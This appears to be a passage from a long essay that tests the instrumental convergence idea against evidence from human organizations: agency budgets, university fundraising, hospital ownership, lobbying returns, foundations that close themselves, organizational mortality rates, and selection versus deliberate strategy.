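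He also assumed that an agency offers the legislature a whole program for a single budget, rather than selling its services one at a time. In the 1971 version, the agency knows what its work costs but the legislature doesn't.

Imagine an agency that cleans polluted lakes at a cost of $11 million each. Legislators would pay up to $20 million to clean the most popular lake, $18 million for the next, and $2 million less for each one after that. (The figures are made up.)

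| Lakes cleaned | Worth to legislators | Lowest possible cost | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | $68 million | $44 million | $24 million |
| 5 | $80 million | $55 million | $25 million |
| 6 | $90 million | $66 million | $24 million |
| 8 | $104 million | $88 million | $16 million |
| 10 | $110 million | $110 million | $0 |

Each lake costs $11 million to clean. Legislators who knew this would order only five cleaned, because the sixth is worth $10 million to them. The agency instead offers to clean ten lakes for $110 million, or none. Ten clean lakes are worth exactly $110 million to the legislators, so they lose nothing by accepting. The agency ends up with twice the efficient budget and spends $11 million on a tenth lake that is worth $2 million. An auditor would find no waste, because every dollar went into cleaning lakes as cheaply as possible.

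In Niskanen's example, where costs rise with output, a bureau produces two-thirds more than a competitive industry would and spends nearly twice as much.

The agency has less reason to be thrifty when its work is cheap. If a lake cost only $4 million to clean, legislators would still pay $110 million for ten, and the agency would need just $40 million. Niskanen expected such an agency to raise its costs to use up the other $70 million.

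### What officials might want instead

In 1974, Jean-Luc Migué and Gérard Bélanger argued that managers care about this spare money, the difference between the budget and the lowest possible cost. They can't take it home, but they can spend it on extra assistants, travel or projects they like. In the table, the difference is greatest at five lakes, which is also the efficient number. A manager who wanted only spare money would clean five lakes and charge $80 million for work that could be done for $55 million.

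Friedman's *Why Bureaucrats don't Maximize their Budgets* makes the same point with two officials. Abe has a budget of $10 million but must spend $9.9 million of it on paper for tax forms, while Bernie has $1 million and no duties. Most people would rather be Bernie. Niskanen listed Migué and Bélanger among the critics who had most influenced him, and he called his book's general theory clearly incomplete (Niskanen 1996).

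The British political scientist Patrick Dunleavy went further and argued that senior officials often have little reason to want growth of any kind. If a pensions agency gets a bigger budget, nearly all the increase goes to pensioners. An official who fights for the increase does that work alone but shares any benefit with colleagues. Dunleavy thought senior officials would rather do interesting policy work in a small office close to the minister. To get it, he thought, they would reshape their departments by handing routine work and the staff who do it to someone else.

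From 1988, the British government moved most civil servants out of central departments' direct management and into separate executive agencies. This fits Dunleavy's theory, but Margaret Thatcher's government ordered the change, so it doesn't show what officials would have chosen themselves.

A small agency can also be powerful. *The Rise of the Bureaucratic State* lists several ways political power may gather in agencies, including size and discretion. Ten officials who decide which drugs may go on sale have more power than a thousand who mail out checks, so even a shrinking budget is poor evidence that an agency has given up influence.

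### Do officials ask for more?

Niskanen's model predicts that spending will rise noticeably when a public service gets cheaper to provide. If the cost of cleaning a lake fell from $14 million to $11 million, the agency would clean ten lakes instead of seven, and its budget would rise from $98 million to $110 million. Well-informed legislators would fund five lakes instead of four and spend about $55 million either way. Research on public services has not supported the model's prediction.

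*The Budget-Maximizing Bureaucrat* (Blais and Dion, 1991) collects other tests of the theory that focus on officials, including studies of how agencies budget in lean times, how public employees vote and what their unions achieve. The studies gave the theory mixed support. Agencies commonly ask for increases, but that doesn't show that they extract all the legislature would pay.

*The Budget-Minimizing Bureaucrat* (Dolan, 2002) compared the spending views of senior federal executives with those of the public. Government Executive (2002) reports that the executives favored extra spending more than the public did for only two of 15 programs, the environment and foreign aid. Even health department officials were less eager than the public to spend more on health care, child care and AIDS research, which their own department handled.

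This comparison is a little biased against the theory, because survey respondents from the public don't have to say which taxes they would raise, and many favor more spending on nearly everything. An official who wanted a sizable increase could look frugal next to them. Surveys that ask state officials about their own agencies avoid this problem. Bowling, Cho and Wright (2004), in *Establishing a continuum from minimizing to maximizing bureaucrats*, used eight surveys between 1964 and 1998 and found that a substantial proportion of agency heads wanted no expansion of their own programs and spending. Arapis and Bowling (2020), in *From Maximizing to Minimizing*, found the same of a notable number of the roughly 9,500 administrators they studied. Governors, client groups, budget rules and the state of public finances all affected who wanted to hold spending down, so some of these officials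 may have adjusted their hopes to what they could get. Their survey answers may also differ from their budget requests.

Officials also seem to gain little personally when their agency grows. In *Agency Growth, Salaries and the Protected Bureaucrat*, Johnson and Libecap (1989) found no significant positive relationship between an agency's growth and its employees' salaries in a random sample of federal white-collar employees. Civil service rules largely insulate pay from the agency's budget. Hood, Huby and Dunsire could not clearly demonstrate that officials in British departments benefited from bigger budgets between the early 1970s and the early 1980s, although they did not dismiss the idea entirely. Company executives have a much clearer reason to want growth, because their pay tends to rise with sales. Officials' salaries are therefore a weaker explanation for an agency's requests for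 money than Niskanen assumed. Belief in the program and the wish for a more important job are stronger explanations.

### Agencies that turn down work

Some agencies have turned down chances to grow. J. Edgar Hoover, who ran the FBI until 1972, kept it out of drug enforcement for decades, reportedly because he feared that dealers would bribe his agents. In the 1980s, Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger resisted giving the armed forces a larger role against drug smugglers. The political scientist James Q. Wilson used cases like these to argue that agency heads often care more about autonomy than about size. By autonomy he meant secure control over a task that suits the agency.

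These refusals fit poorly with budget maximization. They fit better with instrumental convergence, since Hoover was protecting a reputation that had brought the FBI generous budgets and unusual independence. But if both expanding and refusing to expand count as seeking power, the thesis is impossible to refute. It is fairer to say that agencies pursue different means, and that a new duty may reduce one kind of influence while increasing another.

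### Universities and the money they raise

Howard Bowen, an economist who had been president of several universities, claimed in 1980 that universities spend whatever they can raise. *Bowen's Rule* (Popik) reproduces his five laws. The first is that universities mainly want excellence, prestige and influence, and the second is that there is virtually no limit to what they could usefully spend on these. The other three, which follow from the second, are that each university raises all the money it can, that it spends all it raises, and that it therefore spends more and more.

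A food bank could in principle feed everyone in town, but a university that aims for excellence can always benefit from another laboratory. The university is close to Bostrom's picture of an agent whose goal always leaves something more to do.

Kimball (2018), in *Cost Escalation in U.S. Higher Education*, traces the behavior to Charles Eliot, Harvard's president from 1869 to 1909. Eliot wanted "free money," gifts that the university could use for any purpose, and wrote that the universities with the most of it would inevitably outcompete the others. He also thought a university should always run a deficit, because this gave it a reason to ask for more. Free money is a nearly pure example of a convergent means, and Eliot wanted it because it could serve any purpose.

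Harvard had the largest endowment in the United States by 1920. Over the following decade, about 500 other colleges ran their first fundraising campaigns, many of them modeled on Harvard's. Imitation therefore explains part of the pattern. Rivalry also contributes, because prestige is relative and a university that stops raising money falls behind those that continue.

It is less clear that universities' pursuit of money explains their rising costs. William Bowen and William Baumol blamed what they called the cost disease. Professors still teach about as many students an hour as they did fifty years ago, but their salaries have to keep up with wages in industries where machines have made workers more productive. Archibald and Feldman (2006), in *Explaining Increases in Higher Education Costs*, found that between 1929 and 1995 costs in higher education moved much like prices in other services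 that employ highly educated people. If universities' pursuit of money had been the main cause, their costs should have moved differently from those prices.

Kimball's figures for an earlier period don't fit the cost disease. Between 1875 and 1930, American industry became far more productive, yet the cost per student rose by only 27 percent, while commodity prices rose by 17 percent. Universities' total spending rose more than fortyfold, and enrollment rose twelvefold. Much of the growth thus went into universities' purpose of teaching, by reaching more people. Kimball concludes that nobody has proved either theory.

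Bowen's laws are also too strong. Archibald and Feldman point out that selective universities could charge more than they do, since they turn away students who would gladly pay. They give up tuition revenue to get better students, though they would never turn down a larger donation or state grant. Universities also don't spend everything they raise, as Harvard's endowment of more than $50 billion shows. A college that does spend all its income may do so for legal reasons. Martin explains in *The Revenue-to-Cost Spiral in Higher Education* that governments exempt nonprofits from tax so that they will put all their resources into providing more of a service.

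### Hospitals with and without shareholders

Hospitals allow a closer comparison, because charities, investors and governments run them in the same towns. In the 1990s, California paid extra to hospitals that treated large numbers of poor patients. The economist Mark Duggan found that nonprofit hospitals responded much as for-profit ones did, by taking in the poor patients who had become profitable. The nonprofits mostly added the money to their reserves instead of spending it on better care. Public hospitals gained little, because local governments cut their own contributions when the state money arrived.

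Nonprofit hospitals also use market power when they have it. A nonprofit hospital in Santa Cruz, California, bought a competitor in 1990 and closed it. Michael Vita and Seth Sacher, economists at the Federal Trade Commission, found that prices then rose substantially.

Ownership still has some effect on which services a hospital offers. Jill Horwitz found that for-profit hospitals were the most likely to provide profitable services such as open-heart surgery, and government hospitals were the most likely to provide unprofitable ones such as emergency psychiatric care, with nonprofits in between. For-profit hospitals were also quicker to start services that had become profitable and to drop them when payments fell.

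The hospital findings are good evidence that organizations want resources whether or not they have shareholders, but weaker evidence that they want them to serve their mission. Reserves can keep a hospital open through a bad year, but the poor patients in Duggan's study benefited little from the money.

### Lobbying for earmarks

An earmark is money that Congress assigns to a named project. A university with an earmark for a laboratory doesn't have to convince a panel of scientists that the research is worth funding. In the late 1970s, Tufts University hired two lobbyists to get money for a nutrition center, and other universities followed. Academic earmarks grew from less than $17 million in 1980 to nearly $1.7 billion in 2001. Universities aren't allowed to fund candidates, so lobbying is almost their only way to get earmarks. This makes the effect of lobbying easier to isolate for universities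 than for companies.

De Figueiredo and Silverman (2006), in *Academic Earmarks and the Returns to Lobbying*, found that a university's return on lobbying depended on who represented it in Congress. Universities with a senator on the Appropriations Committee, which writes the spending bills, received 3.5 percent more earmarked money when they lobbied 10 percent more. Those with a representative on the House committee received 2.8 percent more. Other universities gained little or nothing. Marginal Revolution's *Academic rent-seeking and direct appropriations* (2005) quotes a press summary that puts the gain at more than $4.50 per extra dollar of lobbying for universities with a member on either committee.

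Most of the well-placed universities didn't lobby. An earlier draft, de Figueiredo and Silverman (2002), covers 2,382 nonprofit institutions over three years, and only about 6 percent of them reported lobbying in any one year. The leading research universities were less likely than others to receive earmarks, apparently because they preferred to compete for grants. Some colleges may have relied on their representative instead of lobbying, since members of the committees directed money to universities back home even when those universities hadn't lobbied. Still, many organizations passed up money that would have served their stated purpose, although lobbying for it seems to have cost a modest amount.

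Earmarks may not have served that purpose very well. Marginal Revolution also quotes research by the economist Abigail Payne, who concluded that earmarked money may increase the number of a university's publications but lower their quality, judged by how often other researchers cite them. Earmarks therefore help a university that wants to be larger but may not help one that wants to be excellent.

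### Cities that hire lobbyists

LSE USAPP's *More US cities are paying to lobby Congress* (2015) reports that the proportion of mid-sized cities lobbying Congress more than doubled between 1998 and 2008. Cities pay lobbying firms to do this even though a mayor can call a senator without registering as a lobbyist.

*Cities as Lobbyists* (Goldstein and You, 2017) studied 1,262 cities from 1999 to 2012. The biggest spenders were New Orleans, Phoenix, Philadelphia, Houston and Tucson, which were not the country's richest cities. Cities lobbied more when they spent much more per resident than their state did, as liberal cities in conservative states typically did. They seem to have sought federal funding for services that their state wouldn't pay for. This looks like lobbying to serve the city's mission, or at least what its voters wanted.

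Goldstein and You estimated the returns to lobbying using the fact that lobbying is easier for a city with a direct flight to Washington. They found that 10 percent more spending on lobbying brought 10.2 percent more earmarked money and 4.7 percent more in grants from the 2009 economic stimulus. The method assumes that direct flights affect federal money only through lobbying, which is doubtful because a city with a busy airport may get transport money for other reasons. *The Returns to Lobbying* used house prices instead of flights and found no increase in earmark awards overall, only larger amounts for the local governments that received one. It also found that cities lobbied more when falling house prices threatened their property tax revenue, so some of this lobbying was an attempt to avoid cuts.

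Cities large and small also hired lobbyists within months of Congress bringing back earmarks in 2021 after a ten-year ban, according to Axios' *Cities turn to K Street for earmarks and infrastructure* (2021). Philadelphia's aviation division hired a firm whose team included Bill Shuster, a former chair of the House transportation committee.

The political scientist Julia Payson writes in Governing's *Lobbying Helps Rich Cities Get Richer* (2024) that cities lobby not only for money but also when state legislatures try to stop them from raising the minimum wage or protecting civil rights. A higher minimum wage adds nothing to a city's budget and may raise its payroll. These campaigns are therefore better evidence than any earmark for the claim that influence is useful for goals other than income. Payson also found that cities received more state money after they began to lobby, and that richer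 cities gained the most.

### Influence without donations

AARP gives nothing to candidates, as Bombardini and Trebbi note, but it has about 38 million members, and older Americans vote in large numbers. Its support helped a Medicare drug benefit pass the House by five votes in 2003. In 2005 it campaigned against President Bush's plan for private Social Security accounts, and the plan never came to a vote.

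AARP's motives are harder to determine. It earns more from letting companies put its name on insurance and other products than from members' dues. Critics of the 2003 law said AARP stood to gain from it as a seller of insurance, and tens of thousands of members quit. AARP may still have believed the law was good for older people. When a nonprofit earns its income from the field it campaigns in, the same lobbying can help its members and bring in money to pay its staff.

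### Foundations that plan to close

A charity that achieves its purpose may look for a new one and carry on, but some foundations decide in advance to spend everything and shut down. Julius Rosenwald, who made his fortune at Sears, helped build about 5,000 schools for Black children in the American South. He required his fund to spend all its money within 25 years of his death, and it closed in 1948. The Atlantic Philanthropies, founded by the duty-free retailer Chuck Feeney, gave away $8 billion and closed in 2020. The Gates Foundation plans to spend about $200 billion and close by the end of 2045.

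The John M. Olin Foundation, which funded conservative scholars, closed in 2005, partly to protect its mission. John Olin feared that later trustees would use his money for causes he opposed, as he thought had happened at the Ford Foundation. Two of Bostrom's subgoals conflicted here, and Olin gave up the foundation's survival to keep its goals intact.

Most large foundations still plan to last indefinitely, and those that don't are closing because a donor required it. Their staff might well have voted to stay open. But a donor who cares about the mission and gains nothing from the organization's growth is close to the kind of agent in the theory of instrumental convergence, and several such donors concluded that spending the money was better than keeping it.

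Chuck Feeney's foundation, Atlantic Philanthropies, sought political influence even though it wasn't trying to survive or grow its endowment. While already planning to close, it put more than $25 million into a campaign for the health care law that Congress passed in 2010.

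## How long organizations last and how hard they try to survive

Foundations that schedule their own closing are unusual, but most other organizations don't last long either. Death rates alone can't show how hard an organization's leaders tried to keep it going, so they don't refute the idea that nearly any organization will try to survive. A restaurant can close even after its owner mortgages her house to save it, while a gravel company whose directors never think about survival may last a century because it owns the only quarry in the county. To judge how hard leaders tried, we have to look at what they did when they had a choice.

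### What counts as an ending

Whether Twitter survived depends on whether one means the company, the staff or the product. Elon Musk bought the company in 2022 and merged it into another of his companies the following year. The legal entity no longer exists and most of its employees have left, but the service still runs under the name X.

Researchers face the same choice, and it changes their results. Glor's *Do innovative organisations survive longer than non-innovative organisations?* (2013) describes a study of US trade associations over 83 years. About 11 percent disbanded, or 33 percent if the count includes those that merged, turned into something else or dropped out of the records. Even a new name can count as an ending. *Organizational Demography* gives the example of the Dutch air traffic agency, which the government renamed in 1998 to suit a more international role.

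Under instrumental convergence, an organization's survival is a means to its mission, so the mission matters most. A cancer charity that merges with a larger one loses its legal existence but may well advance its mission, so the merger doesn't contradict the thesis. A charity that kept its name and offices but gave up on cancer would be harder to explain.

### The ten-year half-life of public companies

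In *The mortality of companies* (2015), Daepp, Hamilton and colleagues studied more than 25,000 publicly traded North American companies between 1950 and 2009. They counted a company as born when it first reported sales in a financial database and as dead when it stopped reporting them. Their estimates of the half-life, the time for half of a group of companies to die, ranged from 7 to 12 years depending on the method. They consider about ten years typical, whatever the industry.

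If half of the companies disappear every ten years at a steady rate, 93.3 percent must survive each year, because 0.933 to the tenth power is about one-half. The hazard rate, the chance that a company alive at the start of a year ends during it, is therefore 6.7 percent. After a century, or ten half-lives, about one company in a thousand would be left.

Such long forecasts are sensitive to the assumed mortality rate. At the 10 percent rate Daepp and colleagues use in their own forecast, only one company in 22,000 would last a century. British records fit the ten-year half-life better. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Corporate Darwinism* (2021) reports that 19 of 1,513 companies survived the 70 years after a 1948 law on company accounts. A ten-year half-life would have left about 12.

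A company's age made surprisingly little difference to its chance of disappearing. Fewer companies disappeared in their first few years on the market, perhaps because they had just raised money from investors, but after that the rate at which surviving companies disappeared was roughly constant. If companies steadily built up resources that protected them, older ones should have been safer. Resources may still help, since companies that were larger at the start tended to last longer.

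Most of these deaths were not business failures. Mergers and acquisitions accounted for 45 percent, bankruptcy for 4.5 percent and liquidation for 3.5 percent. Counting only bankruptcies and liquidations as deaths would lower the hazard rate from 6.7 percent to about 0.5 percent a year. The lower figure is probably too low, because the database gives no specific cause for 28 percent of the deaths, and some of those companies may also have failed.

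### New businesses

Most new businesses in the United States close within ten years. Of those that opened in the year to March 2019, 51.6 percent were still open five years later (Axios, 2025). Of those that opened in 2013, 34.7 percent were still open after ten years (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2024). About 20 percent reach their twentieth year, and 13 percent reach their thirtieth (Sherwood News, 2025).

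These figures somewhat overstate how often firms die. *The Age of Oregon's Private Business Establishments* (Grimoldby, 2026) explains that the official data cover establishments, which are usually single locations, so a coffee chain that closes one shop adds a death to the statistics. Some owners also close a profitable business because they want to retire or have found a better job.

### Are government agencies immortal?

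Of the US government agencies that existed in 1923, 15 percent had disappeared by 1973, according to *The Life and Death of Public Organizations* (Boin, Kuipers and Steenbergen, 2010). Political scientists long believed that agencies almost never disappear. Herbert Kaufman tested this in 1976 with 421 US agencies that had existed in 1923 or 1973, and found that only 27 had ended. That figure understates how often agencies end, because many of the 421 were too new to have had much time to do so.

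Kaufman's method also missed every agency created after 1923 and abolished before 1973. *The Politics of Agency Termination* (Lewis 2002) avoided this problem by following 426 agencies from their creation, starting in 1946. By the end of 1997, 251 of them (59 percent) had ended, although the article gives the figure as 62 percent.

It is easier to compare these counts as yearly rates.

| Organizations | Basis for the estimate | Share ending each year |
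|---|---|---|
| North American public companies | Half gone after ten years | 7 percent |
| New US business locations, first decade | One-third left after ten years | 10 percent |
| New US business locations, second decade | One-fifth left after twenty years | 5 percent |
| Federal agencies that existed in 1923 | 15 percent gone by 1973 | 0.3 percent |
| Federal agencies created from 1946 to 1997 | 251 endings in 6,550 years of agency life | 4 percent |
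| New Deal agencies created from 1933 to 1936 | 47 endings in 1,854 years of agency life | 2.5 percent |

Agencies do get abolished, but their work usually continues. When Congress abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1995, it created the Surface Transportation Board to take over the remaining duties. Glor cites a study of 2,245 changes to federal organizations between 1933 and 1982, in which 14 percent were outright terminations and 49 percent replaced one organization with another.

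An agency's survival also depends heavily on people outside it. Lewis found that an agency's risk of being terminated was about 67 percent higher when the president came from a different party than the president in office when the agency began. The risk was about twice as high when one party controlled both Congress and the presidency. In *Political Learning from Rare Events*, Carpenter and Lewis (2004) found that the risk peaked about five years after an agency's creation, and they suggest that politicians need time to learn whether an agency is any good. But James, Petrovsky and colleagues found that British agencies that missed their targets were no more likely to close than others, while ministers tended to close agencies that previous ministers had created.

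### Directors who sell the company

Twitter's directors at first resisted Elon Musk's takeover but later insisted on it. In April 2022, a day after his offer became public, they adopted a "poison pill," which would let every other shareholder buy new shares at a discount if Musk's stake passed a certain size.

For example, a buyer might own 20 million of a company's 100 million shares, each worth $10. If the other shareholders each buy one new share at $5 for every share they own, the company will have 180 million shares and be worth $1.4 billion, including the $400 million they paid. The buyer's stake will fall from 20 percent to 11, and its value from $200 million to about $156 million. The threat of this loss is usually enough to deter buyers.

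A poison pill can protect managers' jobs, but it can also give directors time to get a better price. Twitter's directors accepted Musk's offer ten days after adopting their pill. The offer was 38 percent above the share price just before he revealed his stake in the company. When he tried to back out in July, the directors sued to make him complete the purchase because shareholders would make more money that way, even though it would end the company's independence.

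For an investor-owned firm, survival is useful only as long as the owners expect to gain more from keeping the firm than from ending it, so solvent companies sometimes shut down. In 1977 Kaiser Industries, a holding company, dissolved itself and gave its shareholders its stakes in Kaiser's steel, aluminum and cement businesses. Blank-check companies, which raise money to buy another business, have to return the money if they don't complete a purchase by a deadline. More than a hundred closed in 2022.

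### Companies that ask for a rescue

Other companies try hard to survive. In late 2008, the heads of General Motors, Ford and Chrysler asked Congress for emergency loans. GM eventually got about $50 billion from the government but went bankrupt in June 2009. A new company, owned mostly by the government at first, bought its main factories and brands. GM's shareholders lost their investment, and its chief executive had already lost his job, but the business kept making cars.

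Companies' requests for a rescue are weak evidence of a general drive to survive. Shareholders in a nearly bankrupt company have little left to lose, so they gain from any chance of a rescue. Managers, workers and suppliers want one too. The profit motive and these private interests therefore predict such requests just as well as instrumental convergence does.

### The charity that outlived polio

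An organization that has achieved its goal is a better test. Russell's coffee-fetching machine has no further reason to survive once it has delivered the coffee.

President Franklin Roosevelt created the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis, now the March of Dimes, in 1938 to fight polio. Jonas Salk began developing a vaccine with the foundation's money in 1951. The foundation's president, Basil O'Connor, compared himself to the head of General Motors with a car that was about to become obsolete. *Marching to a Different Mission* (Baghdady and Maddock, 2008) describes how he recruited Melvin Glasser to be "in charge of worrying" about the foundation's future.

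Glasser commissioned surveys of the public and the foundation's volunteers, drew up 28 criteria for a new mission, and identified 16 problems that needed urgent attention. One essential criterion was that the problem threaten people of every class and region, because the foundation depended on small gifts from millions of people. Its leaders rejected the problems of old age partly because they thought local chapters wouldn't be interested. They were wary of mental illness partly because its stigma would make it hard to win public support.

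Salk's vaccine proved effective in 1955. Three years later, O'Connor announced that the foundation would add arthritis, birth defects and other diseases to its work on polio. The plan didn't impress the public, and donations, which had been falling since the vaccine succeeded, didn't return to their 1954 level of more than $64 million until the 1980s. By 1959, chapters in half of the states were insolvent and owed hospitals about $7 million for treating polio patients. O'Connor had promised to keep paying for this care but ended the program in 1960. Donations began to recover only in 1965, after the foundation narrowed its work to birth defects.

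O'Connor said it would be "a criminal disservice to the American people" to close an organization with so much talent, experience and public support. If the foundation's real goal was public health, he had a good argument, since volunteers and scientific expertise are useful against many diseases. The foundation gave up its arthritis program in 1964, when a reorganized Arthritis Foundation was ready to take over, which suggests it wasn't just trying to keep as much as it could.

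But the foundation's leaders began looking for a new mission before they had achieved the old one, and chose one that suited their fundraising. They also stopped paying for the care of people who already had polio while starting new programs, though they were short of money. The most natural reading is that they wanted the organization to continue and looked for a worthwhile reason. This doesn't fit the thesis, because survival was no longer a means to the foundation's original goal.

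The arthritis charity's local chapters also seem to have valued their independence for its own sake. In the 1950s, the charity's national leaders proposed a merger with O'Connor's foundation, but the chapters voted against it, citing differences in structure and methods. Both organizations wanted to fight arthritis, so that mission would have survived a merger.

### Organizations that finished and closed

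Some organizations do close when their work is finished. Britain's Anti-Corn Law League disbanded in 1846, after Parliament voted to repeal the tariffs on imported grain. Freedom to Marry, which campaigned for same-sex marriage in the United States, closed within a year of the Supreme Court's 2015 ruling in favor of it. The Resolution Trust Corporation, a federal agency that Congress created in 1989 to deal with failed savings banks, closed a year ahead of schedule. New Deal agencies that provided relief during the Depression lasted about eight years on average, compared with 31 for the others, according to Boin and colleagues.

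Some cases fall in between. Britain's Anti-Apartheid Movement dissolved after South Africa's first democratic election in 1994, but its members set up a successor to support southern Africa's development.

These examples are hand-picked, so they can't show how often organizations that succeed choose to close. They do suggest one reason for the difference. A campaign for a single law has a clear end, and its donors and staff know this when they join. O'Connor's foundation had 3,100 chapters and a famous annual collection that would have been very hard to rebuild, so its leaders had much more to lose by closing.

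### Why so many organizations end

High mortality could mean that organizations don't try very hard to survive, that they aren't good at it, or that their competitors are too strong. Competition probably explains much of the early mortality of new businesses. Government agencies often lack the power to save themselves. In 1995 a new Republican majority in Congress dismantled the Bureau of Mines within three months, and more than 1,200 employees lost their jobs. Weak motivation to stay independent explains many of the mergers, since the owners preferred the money.

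Political influence may help organizations survive, as it seems to have helped the Italian firms that employed politicians. But whether an organization continues or closes depends a great deal on who decides. Shareholders can profit when a company ends, and their directors often sell it. O'Connor and his colleagues stood to lose a large organization and had no buyer to pay them for closing it, so they found it another purpose.

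## Selection or deliberate strategy

If organizations that lobby fail less often than others, lobbying will become more common even if no organization takes it up or drops it. This is selection, a change in a population caused by some members lasting longer than others. The same pattern can appear when leaders work out that influence is useful, or when they copy other organizations.

Suppose that 200 of 1,000 organizations lobby and fail at 5 percent a year, while the other 800 don't lobby and fail at 10 percent. No new organizations open, and none changes its conduct. (The figures are made up.)

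| Years passed | Lobbying organizations left | Others left | Share that lobby |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 800 | 20 percent |
| 1 | 190 | 720 | 21 percent |
| 10 | 120 | 279 | 30 percent |
| 20 | 72 | 97 | 42 percent |
| 30 | 43 | 34 | 56 percent |

The share of organizations that lobby rises here through slow selection, but someone who saw only the first and last rows might think that organizations learn to lobby as they get older. The share rises by less than one percentage point in the first year, and lobbying organizations don't outnumber the rest until the 26th. Newcomers can slow the rise further. If a new organization replaces each one that fails, and one newcomer in five lobbies, the share levels off at a third.

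The lower failure rate may also have nothing to do with lobbying. Large organizations are more likely to lobby and less likely to fail, so lobbying could spread even if it doesn't help them survive. Biologists say that such a trait "hitchhikes" on a favored one, and *Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization* applies the idea to organizations. Ignoring size can even reverse a finding. Haveman and David (2008), in *Ecologists and Institutionalists*, report that older New York credit unions seemed safer until researchers took size into account, and then age turned out to raise the risk of failure.

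### Survival without foresight

The economist Armen Alchian set out the classic argument in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (Alchian, 1950). He imagined thousands of travelers leaving Chicago on roads picked at random, only one of which had gas stations. Soon only the travelers on that road would still be moving, and they might look farsighted even though they were just lucky. If the gas supplies moved to another road, the traffic would seem to follow, although no traveler had changed course.

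Alchian thought markets work partly by selection. A firm survives if it makes a profit, whatever its reasons for acting as it did. The profit doesn't have to be the largest possible, because the firm only has to do better than its actual competitors.

He also explained why asking managers about their decisions may not settle much. Suppose wages rise and every employer surveyed says they haven't changed the size of their workforce. Firms that happened to rely less on labor will still have lower costs and a better chance of surviving, so the average surviving firm will use less labor than before.

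Critics had pointed out that managers don't make the calculations that economists' models of profit maximization assume. Milton Friedman (1953) replied that it doesn't matter if managers act from habit or by chance, because firms whose conduct happens to match profit maximization will gain resources and grow, while the others will lose them. Economists can therefore treat firms "as if" they had made the calculations, just as they can treat an expert billiard player as if he had worked out the geometry of his shots.

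Sidney Winter examined this argument in *Economic "Natural Selection" and the Theory of the Firm* (1964). In *Pursuing the Evolutionary Agenda in Economics and Management Research* (2016), he explains that his models supported Friedman's conclusion only under certain assumptions, several of which Friedman hadn't mentioned. He and Richard Nelson later pointed out that the most profitable way of doing business may change with market conditions. For example, an airline that buys its fuel a year ahead will beat its rivals while fuel prices rise and lose to them when prices fall. A long rise in prices could drive out of business the airlines that would have done best afterward. Winter also stresses that large firms set prices and output mostly by standard procedures, which may suit past conditions better than present ones.

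Even where selection works well, it may not favor the firms that earn the most for their owners. *Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley, 2007) discusses a proof of this by Prajit Dutta and Roy Radner. A firm that maximizes the expected value of its dividends keeps only a limited amount of cash, so a long enough run of losses will bankrupt it.

Suppose a firm makes $3 million in a good year and loses $2 million in a bad one, and the two are equally likely. If its owners withdraw anything above $4 million, three bad years in a row will bankrupt it, and such a run takes 14 years on average to occur. A firm that never pays a dividend adds half a million dollars a year on average and becomes steadily harder to bankrupt, but its owners get nothing. Selection can thus favor organizations that accumulate more than their final goals require.

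Friedman allowed that outside money could keep an unprofitable firm going. That money may come from investors with mistaken expectations, as Blume and Easley (2002) show in *Optimality and Natural Selection in Markets*, or from a government. Where officials decide which firms to rescue, as they did in the Hungary that Kornai studied, selection will favor firms with political allies over efficient ones.

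### Old organizations and their replacements

In *The Population Ecology of Organizations* (1977), the sociologists Michael Hannan and John Freeman proposed selection as an alternative to the prevailing view that organizations adapt to their surroundings. They doubted that organizations adapt very much, because an established organization has already paid for its equipment and trained its staff, its managers see only some of the relevant information, and people inside defend their positions. Customers and funders also expect it to be reliable, which requires stable routines. If these pressures are strong, populations change mainly because new organizations replace old ones.

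American brewing fits this account fairly well. When small breweries became popular, big brewers had trouble copying them because drinkers cared whether a beer seemed authentic and already knew the big brewers as mass producers.

Haveman and David's review finds that changing an organization's core features generally raises its risk of failure. For instance, young technology firms in California failed more often after they changed their basic approach to managing employees. Hiring an outside chief executive had no such effect. Change usually hurts organizations that are doing well but may help those that are doing badly, and some organizations have benefited from diversifying after a large shift in their environment.

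This evidence applies less to lobbying than to missions and organizational forms. A steel company can hire a lobbying firm next week without changing how it makes steel. Lobbying does have some inertia, since nearly all companies that lobby in one year do so again in the next, but starting to lobby disrupts a company very little. Turnover therefore more plausibly explains changes in organizations' missions and forms than changes in how they seek influence.

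### Coercion, imitation and professional norms

Organizations can also become alike without many of them failing. When Walter Powell was a young professor, he would see colorfully dressed students run into the bathroom before job interviews and come out dressed for business, according to Stanford GSB's *Unlocking the “Iron Cage” of Corporate Conformity*. He and Paul DiMaggio wanted to know why organizations conform in much the same way. In *The iron cage revisited* (DiMaggio and Powell, 2000), which first appeared in 1983, they argue that the state and the professions have replaced the competitive market as the main force behind this. They describe three routes:

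- **Coercion.** A law or a funder demands a practice. If a foundation requires audited accounts, every charity that wants its money will hire an auditor.
- **Imitation.** Leaders who aren't sure what works copy organizations that seem successful, as other universities may have done after Tufts hired lobbyists.
- **Professional norms.** People with the same training bring the same ideas to each employer. A director of government affairs who moves from a bank to a hospital will probably think that the hospital needs a Washington office too.

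Alchian thought imitation was often sensible, because managers can rarely calculate the best course but can see who is doing well. He also noticed a less admirable reason, which is that people more readily forgive a manager who fails while following the usual rules than one who fails with her own idea. A practice can spread for this second reason even if it has never helped anyone.

### Testing the explanations on political activity

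The most direct test is to follow the same organizations over time. In the example with 1,000 organizations, none of the increase comes from organizations that changed. If most real increases come from organizations that changed, selection can't be the main cause.

Studies of campaign donations suggest that companies give strategically, because donations from their PACs and executives follow committee assignments in Congress. Bombardini and Trebbi also cite research by Stuckatz, who found that employees' donations to a particular candidate tend to rise and fall with those of their employer's PAC. These changes happen within one company and within a few years, which is much too fast for selection among companies to explain. Imitation doesn't explain them well either, since each company responds to the committees that handle its own business.

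The timing of lobbying is further evidence of deliberate strategy, since technology companies lobbied more as the government took more interest in them. If selection were the explanation, we would expect companies that had always lobbied to survive the threat while rivals that lobbied less failed. Still, reacting to a threat takes less foresight than preparing for one. A company that hires lobbyists the week after it receives a subpoena may understand the value of influence, or it may just be following its lawyers' standard advice.

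Selection plays some role. The Italian firms that employed politicians were more likely to survive, so such firms should slowly become more common among older firms. To measure how much of the growth in corporate lobbying comes from turnover among firms, researchers would have to count lobbying by the companies that disappeared as well as by those that lasted.

Very few American cities dissolve in a decade, so nearly all of the growth in the number that lobby Congress must come from existing cities that started lobbying, rather than from the failure of cities that didn't. Voters might have replaced mayors who brought home too little federal money, which would be selection among politicians instead of cities. Cities may also have copied one another. But they lobbied more when they spent much more per resident than their states did, which suggests that many were responding to their own needs.

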